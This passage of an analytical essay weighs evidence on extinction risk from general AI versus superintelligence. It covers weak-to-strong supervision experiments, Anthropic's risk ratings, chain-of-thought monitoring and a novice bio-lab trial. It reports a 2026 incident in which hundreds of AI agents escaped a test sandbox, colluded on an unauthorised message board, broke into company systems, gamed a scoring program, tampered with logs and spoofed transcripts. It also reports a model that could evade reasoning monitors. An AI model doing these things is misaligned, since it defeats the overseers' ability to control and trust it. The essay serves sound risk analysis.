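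Timothy Gowers made a similar calculation. Jacob Tsimerman, who won a Fields Medal in 2026 and then announced that he would leave mathematical research for AI safety, asked Gowers to join the advisory panel of a new institute for mathematicians in that field. Gowers agreed, though he was no expert and had worried more about climate change. He reasons that if mathematicians could lower the risk of extinction by a tenth of a percentage point, they would save more than eight million lives on average. The result depends on the reduction in risk, so it is the same whether the starting risk is 5% or 50%.

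Gowers describes the debate as layers of argument. Newcomers begin with an objection that seems decisive, then meet a standard reply, then an answer to that reply, and so on. In an unpublished conversation with Yudkowsky in January 2025, Gowers's main objection was that AI would have to want things before it could want to kill us. He now places most of his arguments from that time in the bottom layer. He had also avoided the subject, partly because a high estimate would have brought moral duties with it. He asks whether he could face his infant grandson without trying to reduce the risk if he came to believe it was 30% within five years. The 30% is only an example, so it doesn't belong in a list of experts' estimates.

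A table of percentages doesn't show how far each person has got through Gowers's layers. Two people may both say 1%, one because they have never met the replies to their first objection and the other after working through them all. Gowers doesn't claim to have reached the top layer, and says he is too uncertain to try to persuade anyone of a particular position.

### Whether a difference can be sounder than a figure

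The objection to P(doom) might be less serious for a comparison. A person who can't say how likely a bridge is to collapse may still know that thinner beams would weaken it. Similarly, someone might have no reliable estimate for either general AI or superintelligence and still have good reason to think one is more dangerous.

It depends on whether the errors in the two estimates are related. Suppose that one person estimates both risks, and that each estimate has a typical error of *s* percentage points. If *r* is the correlation between the errors, the typical error in the difference is

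*s* × √(2(1 − *r*)).

When *r*, the correlation between the errors in the two estimates, is above 0.5, the difference between the estimates is more reliable than either one. If each estimate is typically off by 15 points, the difference would be off by about 7 points when *r* is 0.9 and about 21 points when the errors are unrelated.

When one person answers both questions in one sitting, the errors in the two answers are probably related. Christiano wrote in 2023 that he might say 33% on one day and 66% on another, although nothing in the world had changed. Pessimism on a given day would presumably raise his estimates for both kinds of AI, so some of its effect would cancel when he subtracted one from the other. How much cancels depends on whether pessimism adds to his estimates or multiplies them. If his real opinions were 5% for general AI and 20% for superintelligence, and pessimism added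 ten points to each, the difference would stay at 15 points. If it doubled both, the difference would rise to 30 points, but superintelligence would still look four times as risky.

Some errors don't cancel, such as the mistaken belief that takeover becomes easy as soon as machines pass human level. A person who holds it will overestimate the gap every time. No past cases exist to correct the belief, so Narayanan and Kapoor's objection also applies to the size of the gap. The direction of the gap can rest on arguments about power or supervision, which people can examine without agreeing on any percentage. But the direction can reverse, as with Christiano's 15% and 8%, when the smarter machines appear only in futures where people have already managed the earlier ones.

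Comparisons between different people have none of these advantages. If one expert gives 50% for superintelligence and another gives 5% for general AI, there is little reason to expect their errors to match. They may also be estimating different outcomes by different deadlines, and deferring to other people's views to different degrees. The 45-point gap would be a less reliable guide to the effect of superintelligence than either expert's rough estimates for both kinds of AI.

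## What experiments and incidents with current AI show

Experts' estimates rest largely on judgement, but some evidence comes from existing AI systems. None of them is superintelligent, and people dispute whether any of them is general AI. Results from these systems need little or no extrapolation to apply to general AI, but much more to apply to superintelligence. A finding can therefore be a good reason to change the survival estimate for general AI but a poor reason to change the one for superintelligence.

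### Weak supervisors and strong students

Nobody can yet test whether people could supervise a superintelligent system, but researchers can let a weak model stand in for the people and a stronger one for the system. Burns, Izmailov and colleagues (2023), in *Weak-to-Strong Generalization*, did this at OpenAI with models from the GPT-4 family. They trained a small model on the correct answers to a task and had it label new examples, mistakes included. Then they trained a much larger model on those labels. They also trained the large model on correct answers, to find the best score it could reach, and measured success by

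gap recovered = (student's score − supervisor's score) / (best score − supervisor's score).

If the supervisor scores 60%, the student scores 75%, and the best possible score is 90%, the student has recovered half of the 30-point gap. A student that copied its supervisor would recover none of it.

| Task | Gap recovered by simple training on weak labels | Effect of a larger student | What helped most |
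|---|---|---|---|
| 22 language tasks, such as judging ethics or sentiment | Over 20% even with very weak supervisors, often over 50% for the largest students | More of the gap recovered | Rewarding the student for confidence in its own answers |
| Chess puzzles | Near zero with the smallest supervisors, over 40% for some small gaps in ability | Less of the gap recovered | Training through models of intermediate size |
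| Predicting which chatbot replies people prefer | About 10%, almost never over 20% | Little improvement | Extra training without labels, still far below the best score |

The students nearly always outperformed their supervisors. A large model has already learned a great deal from human writing, so the supervisor only has to show it which of its abilities to use. The least encouraging result was for predicting which chatbot replies people prefer. This result matters most for safety because predicting preferences is a central step in RLHF. Burns and colleagues concluded that RLHF would probably work poorly on superhuman models without further research.

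With the weakest supervisor and the strongest student, rewarding confidence raised the share of the gap recovered on the language tasks from about 25% to nearly 80%. The method trains the student to keep its own answer when the supervisor disagrees. This helps when the student is right, as it often is on a test with correct answers. If a system had the wrong aims, the same training might reinforce them.

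Later work clarifies when the effect occurs. *On the Blessing of Pre-training in Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2026) examined hundreds of versions of language models saved during training and found that the ability to outdo a weak supervisor appears fairly abruptly during pre-training, the long first phase in which a model learns from huge amounts of text. *Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (2025) deals with supervisors that face unfamiliar data. Its method gives the student labels from several weak supervisors, and the student usually came to rely most on the best one without being told which it was. Even so, *Selective Weak-to-Strong Generalization* (2025) describes existing methods as far from recovering everything a strong model can do. Studies generally find that oversight becomes less reliable as the gap in ability between supervisor and model grows.

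These results are a modest reason to lower the estimated risk from general AI. Such a system would do work that people already do and write about, so pre-training could teach it much of what its supervisors were trying to convey. A superintelligent system would also do work that no human has done. Burns and colleagues warn that superhuman knowledge might be harder to draw out for this reason, and that future models may be much better at imitating their supervisors' mistakes than the large models in their experiment were at imitating small ones. The experiment also measured whether a student gave correct answers, not whether it would keep doing so once it had power over its supervisor. The results therefore give little reason to move the estimate for superintelligence in either direction.

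### The break-in at Hugging Face

In July 2026, several AI models broke out of an OpenAI test of their hacking skills. According to OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026), they got past controls meant to isolate them from the internet, then compromised parts of OpenAI's research systems and those of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and datasets. The models were running with reduced safeguards, and the main one was an internal research model about as large as GPT-5.6 Sol, which OpenAI had released.

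OpenAI let three outside investigators from the AI evaluator METR and the safety group Redwood Research work on its premises for a total of six days. *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt, 2026) describes a hack lasting several days that AI agents coordinated on an unauthorised message board. According to noze's *The METR investigation into the OpenAI and Hugging Face incident*, about 1,200 agents, each supposed to work alone, exchanged more than 70,000 messages there, and about 700 took part in the attack.

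The agents had been assigned a test called ExploitGym. According to Greenblatt's (2026) summary of the investigation, they found a way to cheat on all of it within four hours. They then spent days trying to make the scoring program accept their cheats, and also tried to tamper with logs. METR inferred that the break-in was mainly a way to find out how the scoring program worked. Early reports had explained it more simply, with Fortune (2026) writing in July that the models were looking for the test's answers in Hugging Face's datasets.

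Neither motive involves a wish to harm people, and OpenAI had said from the start that the models were only trying to solve the test. But METR's version is more worrying for anyone who doubts that people can supervise advanced AI, because an agent that studies the scorer is learning how to get credit for work it hasn't done, whereas one that steals answers is cheating on a single test. METR also concluded that 7% of the transcripts it examined were spoofed, so the investigators couldn't assume the agents' records were accurate.

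The incident should raise the estimated risk from general AI somewhat. In July hundreds of agents worked together against their instructions without sharing a hostile aim. They had the same task, and cooperation helped them with it. This weakens a reasonable objection to Karnofsky's argument about hundreds of millions of copies, which is that the copies would rarely share a hostile aim. But the agents were bad at keeping their conspiracy secret, and left tens of thousands of messages that investigators could read. Breaking into a company's servers is also very far from killing everyone, so the incident is better evidence of serious accidents to come than of extinction.

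The incident's implications for superintelligence depend on its cause. According to CyberScoop (2026), OpenAI says the behaviour emerged in its research environment more than two months earlier and calls the incident as much a failure of alignment as of security. If training for persistence on hard problems produced the behaviour, that supports Bensinger and colleagues' expectation that developers who ask for persistent systems will get single-minded ones. If one badly designed training environment produced it, developers can repair that environment, and the incident becomes the kind of visible early failure that Barak expects people to learn from.

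The outside investigation couldn't settle this. Fortune (2026) reports that OpenAI asked METR and Redwood to look only at the events of 7 to 13 July, but the behaviour had developed well before then. According to The Decoder, METR has since said that a full investigation should examine whether particular training runs had reinforced the behaviour, whether the agents would have gone further in other circumstances, and whether the planned fixes would remove the cause. METR thinks this could take weeks or months.

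OpenAI also reports that the guardrails on its public products would have flagged the agents' behaviour as unsafe. If so, the incident is stronger evidence of risks inside AI companies than of risks from chatbots in public use. This offers little reassurance to anyone who fears an intelligence explosion, because the most capable systems would do the AI research driving it inside those companies.

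### What the developers conclude

AI companies publish "system cards" that describe how they tested a new model. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5, dated 22 September, rates the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" but gives no percentage. The company had raised its rating from "very low" to "low" three weeks earlier, in its *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, citing uncertainty after recent disclosures of incidents.

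The less confident rating stayed in place although the new model did very well in testing. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports the best scores of any model so far on an automated audit with thousands of simulated scenarios. Opus 5.5 was much less likely than recent models to exceed the limits set for it or to take actions that are hard to reverse. But a model that respects its user's limits can still help a user with bad intentions. When Anthropic tested Opus 5.5 as an agent without the extra safeguards used in its products, the model refused malicious requests less often than any other model in the comparison.

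Anthropic's *Risk Report* (2026), published in August, explains the "low" rating. The company bases it partly on the view that the models are unlikely to have strong covert capabilities, meaning the ability to do harm unnoticed. It also considers severe hidden misalignment unlikely in the current models, given experience with earlier Anthropic models. If such misalignment exists anyway, the company considers it "somewhat likely" that safeguards would mitigate the harm.

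This reasoning can apply only partly to general AI. A system with a capable person's range of skills might be quite good at covert work, but people could still compare it with many similar predecessors. For superintelligence, the claim about weak covert capabilities would be false almost by definition. Anthropic itself lists two relevant limits of its assessment: capabilities and tendencies "might change suddenly with scale", and models may recognise tests more often than the company believes. The "low" rating is therefore no reason to lower estimates of the risk from superintelligence.

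Outside scrutiny of the rating has been limited. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed the argument on METR's behalf in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. They used only Anthropic's internal version of the report and call their review relatively lightweight. Anthropic could have vetoed publication but made no redactions.

The card for Opus 5.5 also contains evidence about timing. Anthropic found that the model is far from able to replace the company's researchers, and its internal measures don't show that AI has caused a sustained doubling in the pace of development. Someone who had expected automated research to produce superintelligence within months might lower their unconditional estimate of the risk over the next few years, but not their estimate of the risk if superintelligence is built.

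Models like OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra write out their reasoning in a "chain of thought" before they answer or act, and companies monitor that text for signs of bad behaviour. OpenAI reports "a substantial decrease" in how well this monitoring works for Astra, in a model card quoted in The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*. In August, OpenAI had made the same kind of monitoring part of its response to the Hugging Face incident, according to its *Hugging Face Incident Technical Report*.

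A model can be harder to monitor without behaving worse. OpenAI says in its safety overview that Astra could evade the monitors under adversarial conditions, but the evidence comes largely from tests in which researchers told it to try. The company found no sign that the model hides reasoning inside innocent text, and thinks the danger may be mostly confined to tasks that need less reasoning. Overall, Astra was less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to violate security and safety restrictions. But when evaluators can see less of a model's reasoning, they have less evidence to judge whether it really obeys or only does so during tests.

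Safety researchers worry more about the models that may follow Astra. Astra uses a "looped" design, which passes information through the same parts of the network repeatedly, so more of its reasoning can happen without appearing as text. Several experts told Fortune (2026) that other companies would probably copy the technique and take it further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. Daniel Kokotajlo of the AI Futures Project warned that this might happen even if OpenAI goes no further, and called for an industry-wide standard.

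Losing the ability to read an AI's reasoning would raise the risk from both kinds of AI, but possibly more from general AI. People could follow most of a human-level system's reasoning if they could read it, so they would lose a safeguard that works. They might not understand a superintelligent system's reasoning even if it were written in plain English. The loss results from design choices, and companies could still build models whose reasoning people can read.

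### A trial with novices in a biology laboratory

*Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology* (Hong, Kleinman and colleagues, 2026) reports an unusually careful experiment on AI misuse. The researchers randomly assigned 153 people with almost no laboratory experience to use either leading AI models and the internet (77 people) or the internet alone (76 people). Over eight weeks in the summer of 2025, they attempted tasks that together represent the work of making a virus from a known genetic sequence. The AI models ran without the filters that normally block dangerous biology questions.

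Four people in the AI group (5.2%) completed the core sequence of tasks, compared with five in the internet group (6.6%). The AI group did better on some tasks, such as growing cells, where 68.8% succeeded against 55.3% of the internet group, although chance could explain that difference. They also got further through the individual steps. Pooling all the tasks, Hong and colleagues estimated that AI made success on a typical task about 1.4 times as likely, with a plausible range from 0.74 to 2.62. Both groups named YouTube as their most helpful resource. Watching someone handle cells may teach a beginner more than reading instructions does. Novices also often couldn't tell when a model had recommended the wrong materials.

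So few people finished that the trial could easily have missed a real effect. Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without AI and 40% with it. At the rates they saw, they had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success. The trial also made the work easier than it would be for a real attacker, because participants didn't have to obtain materials, set up a laboratory, or combine the steps into one project. It may understate the danger in other ways, because the models are now more than a year old and the users were beginners. Hong and colleagues say their results may not be suitable as an estimate of the worst case.

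Anthropic treats Opus 5.5 as able to help synthesize known biological or chemical weapons, though not novel ones, and has added safeguards. That assessment and the trial can both be right, because they concern models from different years and a company may take precautions long before anyone has shown that a beginner could succeed.

The trial is evidence against a high risk of novices misusing mid-2025 models, so it bears mainly on the risk from AI in general. It should lower the estimated risk from general AI only slightly, because a system with an expert's full range of skills could notice a beginner's mistakes, or direct laboratory robots without a beginner. The result is nearly irrelevant to superintelligence, because most of the feared routes to extinction don't depend on whether a novice can grow cells.

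### Whether survival so far is reassuring

Humanity has survived every AI system built to date. How much that should reassure us about general AI depends on how likely survival would have been even if general AI were deadly. Suppose someone thinks general AI is equally likely to be very dangerous or nearly harmless. To use invented figures, suppose also that the weaker systems of the past had a 0.1% chance of killing everyone if the first view is right, and a 0.01% chance if the second is. Given that humanity survived, this person should lower the probability of the dangerous view from 50% to 49.98%.

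Someone who thinks Astra is already general AI has a better argument, because every month of survival is then direct evidence. But the evidence accumulates slowly. If general AI carried a 10% risk of extinction per year, people would have a 98% chance of surviving the first two months. Even with a 50% yearly risk, the chance would be 89%. Surviving two months would therefore be weak evidence against the most extreme estimates and almost no evidence against Hubinger's.

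Smaller failures are more informative because they happen often enough to count and leave people alive to study them. A long period in which capable agents worked inside companies without breaking out of a test would have been some evidence that general AI would be manageable. The July 2026 incident rules out such a record. Anyone who had counted on that record should lower their estimate of human survival with general AI, even though humanity survived this incident like all the others.

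### From present behaviour to superintelligence

To conclude from Opus 5.5's audit that superintelligence will behave well, or from the Hugging Face break-in that it will behave badly, we need a reason to think that the behaviour would be more common on the way to that kind of superintelligence than on the way to the other.

Bad behaviour by today's models in tests can be much stronger evidence about superintelligence than good behaviour, as an example with invented figures shows. In the example, present methods are equally likely to lead to a safe superintelligence or a dangerous one. Today's models have a 90% chance of behaving well in tests if the outcome is going to be safe. They have a 60% chance if it is going to be dangerous, because a weak system has little to gain from rebelling and some models recognise the tests. Good behaviour then raises the chance of a safe superintelligence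 from 50% to 60%, while bad behaviour lowers it to 20%.

Developers will try to train the bad behaviour away and then test again. If they train on situations very like the tests, the model will probably pass whether or not the underlying problem is gone. If the chance of passing is now 95% in cases that lead to a safe outcome and 90% in cases that lead to a dangerous one, a pass means the estimated chance of a safe superintelligence recovers only from 20% to 21%. The estimate would recover much further if researchers could show that they had removed the cause, so METR's unanswered questions about the origin of the July behaviour matter more than the next set of test scores.

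A model's failure can also be weak evidence about human survival. If careless scoring makes models cheat equally often in futures where humans survive and futures where they don't, cheating shouldn't change the estimate at all. Barak thinks developers can usually trace bad behaviour to something they rewarded, which in effect implies that much of it is weak evidence of this kind.

The best reason to apply results from current AI to superintelligence is that later systems may inherit the same faults if companies keep the same basic training methods. If companies also use each generation to help supervise the next, a system's habits could matter long after it is retired. This reasoning is stronger if superintelligence is expected within a few years than if it is expected in 2060. The argument against it is that no test reproduces the conditions in which a system could really take over, so humanity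 would have to succeed on its first real attempt. Designs also change. Astra's reasoning was markedly harder to monitor than that of GPT-5.6 Sol, which came from the same company in the same year.

A trend across many models is safer to extrapolate than one model's behaviour, but the trends don't all point the same way. In Burns and colleagues' experiments, larger student models recovered more of the performance gap on language tasks but less on chess. Extrapolating these trends to superintelligence would suggest fairly good results if supervising it resembles the language tasks, but almost no recovery if it resembles chess.
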